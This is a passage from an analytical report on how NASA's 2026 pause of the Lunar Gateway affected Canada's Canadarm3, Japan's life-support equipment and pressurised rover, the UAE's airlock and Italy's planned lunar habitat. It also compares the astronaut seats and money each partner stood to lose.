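Another Canadian astronaut, Joshua Kutryk, has since flown to space, launching to the International Space Station at the start of October 2026 (Howell, 2026, *With Kutryk in space, next up is launching a Canadian space strategy*). His flight does not count as the remaining flight NASA promised under the Gateway treaty, because it was not on Artemis II or to Gateway. Hansen will not take that remaining flight as a serving member of the astronaut corps, since he announced that he would move on to other work from September (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada recognizes the career and achievements*).

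### From the first warning to the pause

MDA kept working after the White House first proposed cancelling Gateway in May 2025. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that its chief executive, Mike Greenley, told investors the company's task for most of that year was to "just get your work done" while Congress considered the budget. If spending was even, Canada paid about C$150 million under the main contract between that proposal and the pause. Engineers were still designing for a station in orbit during that time, though not all of the money was wasted.

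Canada's government was also still planning around Gateway. The Canadian Space Agency's annual plan, published on 13 March 2026, included work on the station. To save money, the same plan cancelled a small Canadian rover that was due to land on the Moon in 2029. The government had approved that mission in 2022, and the company Canadensys had assembled a large team of subcontractors for it. Eleven days after the plan was published, NASA announced that it was pausing Gateway, on which Canada's largest lunar project depended.

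The head of the agency, Lisa Campbell, had more warning than her European counterpart. She told Reevely (2026), in *Canada’s space industry faces its moment of truth*, that she had spoken to Isaacman before the Washington event and was "well aware of their plans". She did not say how long before the event they spoke. MDA's Greenley said he had heard strong rumours both ways and had to wait for the announcement like everyone else. Canada's government may have had time to prepare its response, but nothing Campbell said suggests it had a say in the decision.

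### Finding the arm a new job

MDA responded the next day that it would continue working on Canadarm3 and that the technology might have other buyers (Reevely, *NASA halts Lunar Gateway space station*, 2026). In May, the company was still discussing the arm's future with the Canadian Space Agency (Aviation Week, *MDA Space Proceeds With Canadarm3 Work Amid Reset Talks*, 2026).

On 6 August 2026, the agency announced that it planned to "repurpose" its Canadarm3 investments for logistics work on the lunar surface. It would also look at commercial uses, including on space stations in Earth orbit. MDA welcomed the decision. Greenley told investors that the scope of MDA's contract had not changed and that only the use of the designs was being adjusted.

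SpaceQ wrote in August that the technology was "no longer in limbo", but three months later the outlet reported that Canada was still weighing the arm's future. Both reports can be true, because the August decision gave MDA's engineers a new purpose, but Canada did not announce a mission, a launch date or an agreement with NASA to use the result. The agency also spoke of repurposing "investments", which leaves open whether Canada will ever build the arm it originally ordered.

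Greenley says the arm is "very adaptable", and MDA had finished only the preliminary design, so it can make changes before it builds the hardware. Those changes will be substantial. An arm in orbit can hold a load still with almost no effort, but on the Moon, a 100-kilogram load held four metres from the shoulder would put about 650 newton-metres of torque on that joint, and the arm would also have to support its own weight. MDA will therefore need different motors and joints. It will also need better protection against lunar dust, although it had already planned for some dust on spacecraft coming up from the surface. The time delay when controllers operate the arm from Earth would be about the same.

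A commercial station in Earth orbit would require fewer changes, since the arm would still be weightless. Greenley has also mentioned satellite repair, debris removal and private rovers as possible markets. These could be good business for MDA, but selling an arm to a company would not give Canada a flight to the Moon.

Transport is another problem, because the treaty made NASA responsible for launching Canadarm3 and delivering it to Gateway, but not for delivering an arm to the lunar surface. In November 2026, NASA chose eight companies to compete for a decade of cargo deliveries to the Moon, so there may be several ways to get an arm there, but Canada and NASA would have to agree on who pays.

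### The rover and the second flight

Canada has another possible route to a Moon landing. In 2023 it committed C$1.2 billion over 13 years to a lunar utility vehicle, a rover that could carry cargo and help with construction. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *Significant investments to further propel Canadian space exploration* (2023), the aim was to put "the first Canadian on the Moon". The agency is continuing with this rover, which is separate from the small one that Canada cancelled.

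The rover project is still at the study stage. In July 2025, Canada awarded C$14.6 million for studies by Canadensys, MDA and Mission Control, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s new lunar utility rover will help astronauts build a future* (2025). The companies had 18 months to compare rover sizes and tasks, so the studies should finish in early 2027. A rover that loads and unloads cargo would be an obvious place to use Canadarm3 technology, and MDA is working on both.

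MDA also belongs to a group led by the American company Lunar Outpost, which won one of two $220 million NASA contracts for a rover that astronauts can drive, SpaceQ reported. Like Europe's work on HALO, this earns income but not a seat.

Canada has good reason to keep its two claims separate when it negotiates with NASA. Before the pause, it was already planning to offer the rover for a landing, in addition to the flight that Canadarm3 was meant to earn. If it now offers the rover and a redesigned arm together for one landing, it will have spent more than C$2 billion on hardware to replace a flight it had already been promised. NASA can reasonably ask both Canada and Europe for something extra in return for a landing, but Canada can ask NASA to count its work on the arm towards that landing.

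The government has not said publicly how it will approach this. In October 2026 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, confirmed that it was working on a new space strategy. She also said it was considering recruiting more astronauts, according to *Canada considering a new astronaut recruitment campaign, says Joly* (Howell, 2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a replacement for the second flight.

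Canada is also looking for other partners. It has greatly increased its contribution to ESA, and Prime Minister Mark Carney has discussed space cooperation with the leaders of India, Australia and Norway. None of these potential partners can currently offer a Canadian a flight to the Moon, so Canada still has to deal with NASA for the second flight.

### Who pays if nobody uses the arm

MDA's contract is with the Canadian Space Agency, so the company can keep earning fees while the agency looks for a new use for Canadarm3. MDA's robotics revenue rose 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to C$99.5 million, and Payload attributed the increase to Canadarm3. If the arm never flies, Canadian taxpayers will bear most of the cost, because the treaty gives their government no right to a refund from NASA.

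The loss would probably be smaller than the headline totals. As in Europe, the companies that did the work would keep the skills they gained. Canada could also save part of the 2019 commitment, since it would not have to run the arm at Gateway. Operations appear to have been planned for at least twenty years, as the treaty provides for NASA to consider what Canada might earn for continuing "after the first twenty years".

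That saving for the government would mean less work for industry. MDA could have expected contracts to maintain the arm and supply spare parts throughout those two decades, and smaller Canadian companies would have had a share. MDA can try to replace the lost work by selling its robotics to others. If it succeeds, its shareholders will earn a return on technology that taxpayers helped fund, while the government will gain mainly through jobs and taxes.

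## Japan's life-support equipment and pressurised Moon rover

Japan made two bargains with NASA. In 2022 it agreed to supply Gateway with life-support equipment, batteries and a cargo delivery in return for one flight to the station. In 2024 it agreed to build a pressurised rover, in which astronauts can live and travel on the Moon without spacesuits, in return for two flights to the lunar surface. The pause in work on Gateway left the flight promised in 2022 without a destination, but NASA kept the rover in its plan for a Moon base. Japan was the only Gateway partner at the time that had already been promised landings.

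### The Gateway seat

Japan signed its Gateway memorandum at the end of 2020 without securing a definite flight. It promised reasonable efforts to supply equipment. Under Article 7.1, NASA would provide crew opportunities to Gateway "as mutually agreed, under other arrangements". The article gives no number, and NASA would still have to agree to any flights. NASA's press release mentioned only an "intent" to provide them, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Japan and NASA Formally Agree to Gateway Cooperation*. Europe had secured three flights two months earlier, and Canada had secured two flights.

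But Japan's own duties were almost as vague. The memorandum lists "Habitation Capability Infrastructure Functions" and "Logistics Resupply" without quantities, so Japan could delay committing to particular equipment until it knew what it would get in return.

On 18 November 2022, Japan's science minister, Keiko Nagaoka, and NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, signed an arrangement that settled the details. The date comes from a notice by the minister's department, MEXT's *永岡大臣がネルソンNASA長官と会談し、ゲートウェイのための日米間の協力に関する実施取決めに署名* (2022). Under MEXT and NASA's *Implementing Arrangement*, NASA is to provide one flight to Gateway, and Japan is to provide:

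- environmental control, temperature control, cameras and batteries for I-Hab, the European living module;
- matching hardware for a second European module, which SpaceNews describes as batteries for the refuelling module;
- batteries for HALO, the first American living module;
- one cargo flight, with a target date of 2030, carrying four tonnes in a pressurised hold and arriving within 30 days of launch.

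The environmental equipment controls the circulation and pressure of the air, according to a leaflet from JAXA, Japan's space agency.

The later arrangement therefore replaced an intention with a specific number of flights, but it still set no date. It also has little legal force of its own, because by its own terms it is not an international agreement and creates no rights or obligations under international law. If the two texts conflict, the memorandum governs, and it specifies no number of flights. If NASA refused to fly a Japanese astronaut to a working Gateway, Japan would have to rely on the memorandum, which is the less specific text.

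One clause could let Japan use some credit outside Gateway. If Japan's cargo ship turned out to be significantly more capable than the arrangement required, NASA would consider the surplus as a contribution to its wider exploration programme, alongside Japan's future proposals. The clause covers only extra cargo capacity and doesn't specify how much credit Japan would get.

Japan's Gateway role was also vulnerable because most of its equipment was to go inside other partners' modules. JAXA was to work directly with ESA on the I-Hab hardware and deliver it to ESA for installation. Japan therefore depended on NASA to build the station and on Europe to build I-Hab.

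### The rover and the two landings

The rover falls under a framework agreement on space cooperation that Japan and the United States signed in January 2023, which is separate from the space station agreement. Nelson and Masahito Moriyama, by then Japan's science minister, signed the rover arrangement under the framework agreement on 9 April 2024. MEXT and NASA's *Implementing Arrangement* (2024) commits NASA to "reasonable efforts" to provide two flights to the lunar surface.

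NASA decides when those flights happen. It must consider Japan's request for the earliest possible seats, the programme's progress, and milestones such as the rover's first deployment on the Moon. NASA could fly a Japanese astronaut before the rover arrives, as it flew Canada's Jeremy Hansen before Canada delivered a robotic arm, but it could also wait.

| | Gateway arrangement | Rover arrangement |
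|---|---|---|
| Signed | November 2022 | April 2024 |
| Japan provides | Equipment for three modules and one cargo flight | A rover, its control centres, spares and maintenance |
| NASA provides | One flight to Gateway | Two flights to the lunar surface |
| Target date | 2030 for the cargo flight | 2031 for the rover's launch |
| Legal basis | The Gateway memorandum | The 2023 framework agreement |
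| Deadlocks | NASA chairs the boards and can decide | Joint chairs, then NASA's head and Japan's science minister |
| Leaving | One year's notice, under the memorandum's exit terms | One year's notice and a duty to try to limit the harm |

NASA has to launch, land and unload the rover, and carry crews to it. Japan has to design and build it, prove that it is safe, and deliver it to a site in the United States. Japan must also maintain the rover and supply its spare parts for ten years after deployment or until the end of 2050, whichever comes first. Both Japanese astronauts could fly in the first few of those years, and Japan would still owe the rest of the maintenance.

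Japan has more say over the rover than it had at Gateway. If the joint chairs of the main board disagree, neither has a casting vote, although NASA keeps authority over Artemis missions as a whole. The arrangement confirms that JAXA will own the rover and, unlike Gateway's, does not require Japan to hand over its hardware and drawings if it leaves.

However, the two landings are not legally secure. Like the 2022 arrangement, the 2024 one creates no rights under international law. It also lacks the Gateway memorandum's promise of "appropriate recognition" for work already done. The arrangement's wording did little to protect Japan's landings in 2026, which survived because NASA still wanted the rover.

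In April 2024 the two countries' leaders also announced a shared goal for a Japanese astronaut to be the first non-American on the Moon. The arrangement does not include this goal, so NASA could land a European first without departing from its terms.

### A vehicle that is also a house

JAXA is developing the rover with Toyota. Two astronauts will be able to live in it for up to 30 days, down from the 42 originally planned, according to jatan.space. The arrangement specifies neither a range nor a cost, so it can't be used to compare the price of Japan's seats with the €200 million or more that each European seat cost.

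Japan has never designed a complete crewed system. MEXT's *月面探査等における当面の取組と進め方について 2026（案）* (2026), a draft policy paper on lunar exploration, lists the main technical problems. The wheels and drive have to work on lunar ground in low gravity, and the solar panels have to be large but fold away for the journey. The rover has to store enough energy to last the long lunar night. Toyota is leading a government-funded project on regenerative fuel cells, which use solar power to split water into hydrogen and oxygen and later recombine them to produce electricity. The ministry expects this work to be useful on Earth too, so some of Japan's spending would keep its value even if the rover never flew.

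NASA's surface-first plan makes the rover more important. Under the old plan, crews would have spent part of each mission living on Gateway. Now NASA wants them to stay on the Moon, but it will not have a permanent habitat there for years. According to MEXT's *国際宇宙探査及びISSを含む地球低軌道を巡る最近の動向* (2026), a July briefing, the first phase of the base runs until 2029 and consists mainly of robotic landings and tests. NASA places Japan's rover in the second phase, from 2029 to 2032, and Italy's habitat and Canada's utility rover in the third. For a year or more, the Japanese rover could therefore be the only place on the surface, apart from the landers, for a crew to live.

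NASA has also ordered two smaller rovers from the American companies Astrolab and Lunar Outpost, but astronauts will have to wear spacesuits to drive them. Xinhua's *NASA advances lunar rover development for future Moon Base* (2026) gives their range as up to 10 kilometres on a charge. They are designed to support up to three moonwalks per mission. They therefore suit short trips from a lander or base, while the Japanese rover could take a crew away for weeks.

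NASA's first landings do not depend on the rover, because NASA plans them for 2028, three years before the rover's launch. If Japan withheld the rover, this would harm plans for the Moon base but would not stop the United States from landing before China.

### Japan's response in 2025 and 2026

Japan had some reassurance before the White House proposed cancelling Gateway. In February 2025, Trump and Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, confirmed that their countries would continue to cooperate on Artemis. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Reaffirms U.S.-Japanese Artemis Cooperation*, this mattered because comments by Trump and Elon Musk had raised doubts about whether the programme would stay focused on the Moon.

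After the budget request in May, JAXA's president, Hiroshi Yamakawa, said Japan "must respond" if the United States was considering a better alternative "in terms of budget or economics", according to NDTV. The Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA’s Gateway partnerships in the face of ‘Ignition’* (2026) describes JAXA as offering to support cheaper lunar missions and fit its contributions to NASA's preferred goals.

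The offer made sense because Japan had no other way to get its rover and astronauts to the Moon. But Yamakawa does not seem to have publicly attached a condition, such as keeping the number of Japanese flights the same. A partner that offers to adapt before it is asked may keep its place in the programme, but it also gives the lead country less reason to pay for the change. There is also no clear evidence that the offer influenced NASA, which had its own reasons for choosing a Moon base.

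In November 2025, six months after the request, Japan moved the rover into its basic design phase. This increased Japan's commitment while the White House's plans for Artemis were still in dispute, although most of the expensive manufacturing was yet to come.

Japan then secured another political endorsement in March 2026, the month of the pause, when Trump met the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The space passage in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting, reproduced by Townhall, names Japan's rover as part of the return to the Moon and promises more cooperation on the "NASA-led Moon base". It does not specify how many Japanese astronauts will land, or when.

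When NASA presented the base on 24 March, it did not explain what would happen to the Gateway partners' investments or give the partners new roles beyond surface hardware they had already agreed to provide, according to Moon Monday's *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA’s ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan*. Japan was well placed because it had already agreed to provide surface hardware.

### What happened to the Gateway equipment

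Japan's Gateway work is in much the same uncertain state as Europe's and Canada's. MEXT's *月面探査等における当面の取組と進め方について2026【ポイント】（案）* (2026) is a summary that compares the August 2026 draft policy with the 2024 policy. The new draft replaces the earlier section on building, operating and using Gateway with one on responding to NASA's "Pause & Pivot".

The draft says Japan and the other partners will review Gateway's future with NASA. In that review, Japan aims to make the technology and knowledge from its life-support work usable on the lunar surface and in low Earth orbit. MEXT notes that NASA had agreed to one Japanese flight to Gateway, but does not propose a replacement.

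JAXA probably has to keep supporting I-Hab's design while ESA continues towards the module's critical design review. If ESA then drops the module, Japan will have equipment built for a European interior that nobody is manufacturing.

Even so, Japan has several ways to reuse the work:

- The rover needs its own life support. Engineers who learned to manage air and temperature for I-Hab can apply much of that knowledge to a cabin for two people, though they would have to adapt the equipment to lunar gravity.
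- Stations in Earth orbit need similar systems. During his stay on the International Space Station in 2025 and early 2026, the Japanese astronaut Kimiya Yui tested a device for removing carbon dioxide, intended for future exploration.
- The Gateway cargo ship was to be a version of the HTV-X, which first flew to the International Space Station in October 2025. Japan plans to keep improving the HTV-X for Earth orbit, so it loses mainly the changes specific to Gateway.

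None of these uses would replace the lost flight. Japan's best chance of replacing it may be a clause in the rover arrangement that lets the two sides agree on additional contributions in return for more astronaut places on the surface. Japan could offer life-support equipment for the base under that clause and ask NASA to count the work Japan has already done for Gateway. NASA could refuse or, as with Europe and Canada, ask for something extra.

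The rover bargain itself appears unchanged. In August 2026, the ministry still listed a 2031 launch target and two Japanese landings. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a delay or a change in the number of flights, or to have said on which missions the astronauts would land.

### Foresight, separate contributions or luck

Japan deserves some credit for foresight. Landing on the Moon was the purpose of Artemis from the start, so surface hardware was a safer choice than hardware for Gateway, an optional stop on the way. But there is little sign that Japan expected the station to be paused. The rover arrangement describes Gateway as helping to make exploration sustainable, and in its lunar policy three months later, Japan still assumed the station would go ahead.

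Keeping its two contributions separate probably protected Japan more than simply having two. Europe's service modules and Gateway hardware had earned flights only to the station, so the pause affected all three flights. Japan's rover earned flights to the Moon's surface under a separate agreement, so NASA could pause Gateway without renegotiating the rover agreement. If both Japanese contributions had earned flights to the station, Japan would have had much less protection.

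Japan's rover survived rather than its Gateway life-support equipment by luck. In 2025 the White House wanted to move exploration money towards Mars, and NASA could have adopted a plan with little use for a large lunar rover. If the United States had kept Gateway as a staging post for Mars and abandoned the base, Japan would have kept its one flight to orbit and lost both landings. Separate agreements would still have saved part of Japan's investment, but they could not ensure that it kept the more valuable part.

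The August draft suggests that Japan now wants to rely less on luck. It calls for Japan to become able to reach the Moon on its own and to build basic infrastructure there, partly to make its contribution indispensable to other countries. Japan is also working with India on a mission to look for water near the lunar south pole, for launch in fiscal 2028 or later. These projects would give Japan more to offer but would not carry its astronauts to the Moon.

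### What could still strand the rover

A delay to the landings is the most likely threat. MEXT counts about four earlier changes to the Artemis launch schedule. *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026) reports that NASA was still aiming for 2028 in late October, but neither SpaceX's lander nor Blue Origin's has carried a crew to the surface. Moon Monday reported in March that NASA's independent safety panel thought it "probably not achievable" to have SpaceX's lander ready for a crew within the next few years. Blue Origin's lander gives NASA an alternative. If both are late, NASA can postpone Japan's flights without breaking the arrangement, because their timing depends on the programme's progress.

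The rover also needs its own lander. By March 2026, companies had attempted only four deliveries to the Moon under NASA's commercial programme, all with small landers, and only one had fully succeeded. The rover, designed to house two people for a month, will need a far larger lander. NASA hopes to use large cargo landers in the 2030s, and a delay to them could leave a finished rover in storage. Unlike a life-support system, the rover would have no obvious use in Earth orbit.

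NASA might also find another supplier. Astrolab and Lunar Outpost are due to have rovers on the Moon by 2028, three years before Japan's. If they work well, one of the companies could propose a pressurised model, and the White House has shown with Orion that it is willing to replace a government vehicle with a commercial one. Designing a safe cabin would take a company years, and Japan would have a head start. Japan is also supplying its rover without charging NASA, so a commercial rival would need an advantage other than price, such as earlier delivery or a better fit with the base.

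Japan's bargaining position will weaken as it spends more on the rover. The vehicle is still in basic design, so Japan can slow the work at moderate cost if the landings are delayed. Once it has paid for most of the manufacturing, it will depend on NASA both to deliver the rover and to fly its astronauts. Japan would do better to ask for a place on a named mission before then.

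## Two bilateral deals: the Emirati airlock and the Italian lunar habitat

The United Arab Emirates and Italy each made a deal with NASA outside the partnership that Europe, Canada and Japan joined in 2020. In January 2024, the UAE agreed to supply Gateway's airlock in return for one flight to the station. The Gateway pause left both the airlock and the flight without a use. A week after the pause, Italy signed a statement of intent to supply a habitat for the Moon base. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, says Italy is committing over $5 billion and will have two astronauts on the Moon. The only Italian funding for the habitat that appears to be public is €130 million for design work.

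### The Emirati airlock

The 2020 memoranda left Gateway's airlock to Russia, which never joined. The UAE filled the gap under terms that NASA announced in January 2024. The Mohammed bin Rashid Space Centre in Dubai would provide and operate the airlock and supply engineering support for the station's lifetime. NASA would fly one Emirati astronaut to Gateway on a later Artemis mission, which it did not specify. Two Emiratis had already visited the International Space Station, but this astronaut would have been the first Emirati in lunar orbit, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE Announces its Participation in Nasa’s Lunar Gateway Station* (2024).

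Neither side appears to have published a price. The Atlantic Council calls the airlock "multi-million-dollar", which is too vague to indicate what it cost. Little public information exists about how far the work had progressed by 2026. Dubai's crown prince had given 2030 as the completion date, so a large part of the manufacturing may still have remained when NASA stopped.

Three days after the pause, the Emirati space centre said that its engagement with Artemis and its partnership with NASA "continue" (Khaleej Times, *UAE welcomes new direction as Nasa pauses Gateway lunar project*, 2026). In its statement, the centre did not mention a new use for the airlock or a replacement for the flight. Canada and Europe were more cautious in public.

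The UAE had good reason to be agreeable because the airlock was its only hardware contribution to Artemis, so it had nothing else to bargain with. It is also not a party to the 1998 space station agreement. The text of its arrangement with NASA does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE has even the right to "appropriate recognition" that Japan and Canada have.

NASA has kept working with the UAE. In June 2026, Emirati astronauts took part in NASA geology training in New Mexico (Combs 2026, *UAE astronauts prepare for Moon by training in New Mexico*). The training is mildly encouraging because geology is most useful to someone who will walk on the Moon, but it costs NASA far less than a seat. By early December, neither side appeared to have announced a new flight.

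The UAE has one other possible partner, China. The Atlantic Council notes that the two countries have signed a memorandum on the International Lunar Research Station, China's planned Moon base. This may give Washington a reason to keep the UAE content. Openly threatening to turn to China would be risky, though, and the memorandum is still far from securing a flight.

### What Italy has signed

Italy was dealing with NASA directly long before the pause. The public documents and contracts are these:

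- September 2020: Italy and NASA sign a joint statement of intent on lunar exploration, a month before ESA signs its Gateway memorandum. The text, published by the Italian Space Agency as ASI (2020), expresses a "mutual desire" to develop the cooperation further.
- June 2022: The Italian agency and NASA agree to carry out a preliminary design study of a surface habitat, according to ASI (2022).
- February 2025: The Italian prime minister's office agrees to give the agency up to €130 million to develop the design and key technologies.
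- July 2025: The agency gives Thales Alenia Space Italia a two-year contract for the preliminary design, as described in Startmag's *Artemis, this is how the Italy-USA axis towards the Moon is strengthened*.
- 31 March 2026: Isaacman and Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister responsible for space, sign a statement of intent on the Moon base. Urso said Italy would get a seat for at least one astronaut, according to European Spaceflight's *Italy Signs Agreement with NASA to Cooperate on Moon Base*.

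On 15 September 2026, Isaacman gave much larger numbers. According to Parsonson, he told a US Air Force conference that the Italians were "committing over $5 billion to building one of the first habitation modules" and that two Italians would reach the lunar surface as a result. He did not say over how many years Italy would spend the money, or whether the sum included what it had already committed.

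The February 2025 agreement, published by the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2025), is far more cautious. It lasts three years and splits the money into phases of up to €50 million, €50 million and €30 million. A committee of ministers must approve the start of the second and third phases. If it refuses, the work ends at no further cost to the government.

Italy's Court of Auditors asked the prime minister's office what the €130 million would pay for, because the papers it had received described the activities only in general terms. It also noted that the agreement seemed to contain no penalties for misusing the money. The office replied by citing controls, including the ministers' approval between phases.

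At current exchange rates, €130 million is roughly 3 per cent of Isaacman's $5 billion figure. The rest could be an estimate of the cost of building the habitat, and perhaps of operating it. Italy would have to spend over $700 million a year to reach $5 billion by the planned launch in 2033, or about $300 million a year if the sum also covered the habitat's ten-year working life. Italy may have privately committed more, but there is no public sign that its parliament has approved the money. Isaacman was also presenting the deal as an example for other countries, which gave him a reason to quote the largest number he could defend.

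NASA and Italy may clarify this on 8 December, when they are due to present their plans at the Italian embassy in Washington (Low, 2026, *NASA, Italy to Provide Update on Moon Base Plans*). The event notice disclosed no new agreement or funding (EconoTimes, 2026, *NASA, Italy to Discuss Moon Base Plans at Dec. 8 Washington Event*).

### The habitat and its builder

The Multi-Purpose Habitat is a pressurised module that astronauts would live in on the Moon and use as a base for work outside. Experiments would run inside it with or without a crew, and it would be able to move across the surface. Its designers have to deal with extreme temperatures, abrasive dust, radiation, tiny meteorites and low gravity.

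Thales Alenia Space Italia is developing the Italian lunar habitat in Turin. Its parent company is two-thirds French-owned, and the Italian company Leonardo owns the rest. The habitat gives the company new work after it lost much of its expected Gateway business to the pause.

NASA has cleared Italy's habitat module to move towards a preliminary design review in 2027, according to Behind the Black's *NASA approves lunar habitation module design from Italy’s space agency*. Engineers use that review to check that a design can meet its requirements before they work out the details. Isaacman said the module would "likely" be the first real habitat to reach the lunar surface, but Italy is still years from manufacturing it.

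### What a seat on the surface costs

Five billion dollars for two astronauts works out to $2.5 billion per seat. That is roughly ten times the lowest estimate of what each of Europe's Gateway seats cost, about €200 million, although those flights would have gone only to the station.

The $2.5 billion is an upper bound on what Italy would pay for each flight, because it would be accurate only if Italy got nothing else for its money. Most of the money would probably go to Italian companies and their workers. If Italy valued that industrial work at $4 billion, the two flights would cost it the remaining $1 billion, or $500 million each. If Italy would have built the habitat anyway, the flights would cost it nothing extra.

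The industrial work is probably worth less than $5 billion, since the same engineers could have worked on something else. The bound also depends on Isaacman's numbers. If the habitat goes over budget, or if NASA provides only the one seat that Urso mentioned in March, each seat will cost more.

The exchange looks attractive for NASA. A $5 billion habitat would equal a quarter of the $20 billion NASA plans to spend on the base over seven years. In 2025 the White House put the cost of each SLS launch at $4 billion, or $1 billion for each of Orion's four seats, excluding the spacecraft and the lander. But NASA would be flying those missions anyway, so taking two Italians mainly means giving up two seats that other astronauts would have filled.

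### Italy's reasons

Italian Space Agency head Teodoro Valente calls the habitat "a national and strategic investment" in Il Sole 24 Ore's *From the agreement with NASA an assist for the space industry*. He compares it with a 1997 agreement between his agency and NASA that led to Italian companies building about half of the International Space Station's living modules. Italy wants to keep that speciality now that the station is nearing retirement.

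Smaller companies also hope to benefit. Argotec, which supplied small satellites for two NASA missions, says this work showed other customers it was reliable. D-Orbit expects a lunar base to create demand for transport and communications. These are the companies' own views, but Italy's exports of satellites and space components did rise from just over €300 million to more than €500 million in 2025.

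Under a direct deal, Italy can also expect to choose who flies, without waiting for two other countries to go first. ESA had planned to send an Italian to Gateway after a German and a Frenchman, and even for Artemis III, it was NASA that chose Luca Parmitano.

### What separate deals do to Europe's position

Italy signed its deal on 31 March 2026. The next day, ESA's Josef Aschbacher told the news agency AFP that he still had to negotiate what Europe would offer in return for landings. A surface habitat would have been an obvious contribution, but Italy had just offered one on its own behalf.

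NASA seems to prefer dealing with countries individually. *Space Exploration Non Paper* (2026), which appears to be an American diplomatic briefing, describes NASA's bilateral meetings with partner countries on 24 and 25 March. In the autumn, Isaacman said that seeking consensus among countries had sometimes slowed the mission, and that the president wanted only good deals. Emarat Al Youm's *«ناسا» تشترط صفقات مجدية لمشاركة الدول في رحلات القمر* (2026) reports these remarks and presents Italy and Japan as the models for other countries.

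This approach could turn ESA's members into competitors. Suppose Germany, France and Italy could each build something useful for the base, and NASA had only a few landings to offer Europeans. Together, the three could hold back new hardware until NASA gave them credit for their work on Gateway. But if one accepted a separate deal, NASA would need the other two less, and fewer seats would be left. So each country would have a reason to settle first, although all three might have got better terms by holding out together.

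The base at the lunar south pole also has a limited number of "parking spaces", so NASA has to be selective about its partners, according to Burrau (2026) in *USA skjerper kravene til rom-partnere*. NASA has already promised two landings to Japan and, by Isaacman's account, two to Italy. Ruher (2026) warns in *Course à la Lune* that Argonaut, the cargo lander that ESA hoped to exchange for landings, could be left out.

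Italy's price may also make ESA's negotiations harder. NASA can now point to a European government apparently willing to spend $2.5 billion per landing. ESA can answer that Italy is buying new flights, whereas Europe is asking NASA to replace three it had already promised.

The Italian deal can also be seen more favourably. The Italian Space Agency says its flights will "add to" those available through ESA, so more Europeans could reach the Moon. A habitat also needs power, communications and deliveries, which other European countries could provide. And by 2026 Italy had already been working on the habitat with NASA for almost four years, so the deal was not a sudden break with its European partners.

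The effect on ESA depends largely on whether NASA treats the Italian seats as additional to ESA's own. European Spaceflight noted in April that it was unclear whether ESA would keep any of its flights, and the question was still unsettled in early December. If NASA lands two Italians and then decides that Europe has had its share, Germany and France will have lost out to another ESA member. Italy could reduce that risk by giving up its place in ESA's flight order, so that ESA needed two seats from NASA instead of three, but there is no public sign that it has offered to.

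### Is Italy better protected than the Gateway partners?

Italy's written agreements give it less protection than Canada's did. Canada's treaty specifies two flights and requires consultation and "appropriate recognition" if NASA changes its plans. A statement of intent like Italy's normally records what two governments hope to do and does not bind them. The 2022 agreement covered only a design study. Neither government appears to have published a binding text that promises Italy a landing.

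Italy expects to sign a firmer agreement. Under the February 2025 agreement, the Italian agency and NASA are to begin the second phase of design work by signing an implementing arrangement, a joint plan for the work, or both. By May 2026 the habitat had passed the review that ended the first phase, so the signing may be close. Japan's rover arrangement is a likely model, but it gives Japan's two landings little legal protection.

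Italy's main advantage is that it has committed little money so far. It can stop after any design phase, and it could lose at most €130 million on that work. Europe and Canada had spent several times as much when NASA paused Gateway. The habitat also fits NASA's current plan, as Japan's rover does.

Neither advantage will necessarily last. Most of the spending will come after the design review in 2027, and the habitat would be worth little without a Moon base. It is due to launch in 2033, more than four years after the next US president takes office. NASA paused Gateway less than six years after signing its first agreement with a partner, and Italy needs the Moon base to survive for longer than that before its habitat launches.

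## Why some partners lost more than others

By March 2026, NASA had promised the four Gateway partners nine seats. Six were on flights to Gateway, and all six lost their destination when NASA paused the station. NASA did not withdraw the other three, which were Canada's seat on Artemis II and Japan's two on lunar landings. So the number of seats each partner lost depended mainly on where its astronauts were due to go. It is harder to say how much money each partner lost, or why some are better placed than others to recover something.

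### The bargains compared

Europe and Japan each appear twice in the table because each made two kinds of contribution. Italy made its deal after the pause and is included for comparison.

| Contribution | Spent by March 2026 | Seats promised | Seats flown | Other use for the hardware | Current offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe: six Orion service modules | Unknown share of about €2 billion | Two modules help pay for the three Gateway seats below; the others cover station costs | None | None ready; ESA proposed studying a cargo tug | NASA still needs the modules, but has agreed no landings in return |
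| Europe: two modules and a radio system for Gateway | Unknown; projects worth "hundreds of millions of euros" | Three, to Gateway | None | Under study | One seat on Artemis III, which may or may not count towards the three |
| Canada: robotic arm | Roughly C$600 million (estimate) | One on Artemis II, one to Gateway | One | Cargo handling on the Moon, or commercial stations | None announced for the second seat |
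| Japan: life support, batteries and a cargo flight | Unknown | One, to Gateway | None | Rover life support, stations in Earth orbit | None announced |
| Japan: pressurised rover | Unknown | Two landings | None | None obvious | Both landings still stand |
| UAE: airlock | Unknown | One, to Gateway | None | Unknown | None announced |
| Italy: lunar habitat | Unknown; up to €130 million authorised | Two landings, according to NASA's head | None | Little without a Moon base | Two landings, with no binding text published |

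Europe and the UAE lost the destination for every seat they had been promised, while Canada lost it for half of its seats and Japan for a third. Nobody can rank the partners by spending, because only Canada's is known even roughly. Novaspace, a consultancy, calls ESA the most exposed partner because ESA designed its contributions specifically for Gateway and was counting on them for access to crewed flights. That judgement is reasonable, but it is not based on a comparison of what the partners spent. Novaspace gives $4.4 billion both as the total for all publicly disclosed Gateway contracts from NASA, ESA and Canada and as NASA's own spending between 2019 and 2025, so the partners' share cannot be calculated from its figures.

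### Calculating a loss

When the lead country cancels, a partner's loss is:

Loss = money spent − value of benefits delivered − salvage value

A hypothetical partner country has spent $1,000 million on hardware in exchange for two flights, each worth $300 million to it. The lead country cancels after one of the partner's astronauts has flown. Another programme would pay $250 million for the hardware, but converting it would cost $100 million, so its salvage value is $150 million. The partner's loss is 1,000 − 300 − 150, or $550 million.

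This country was paying $1,000 million for flights worth $600 million, so it would have signed only if it expected at least $400 million of other value. For most space agencies, that means work for companies at home. If the jobs and skills from that work were in fact worth $400 million, the country's loss falls to $150 million.

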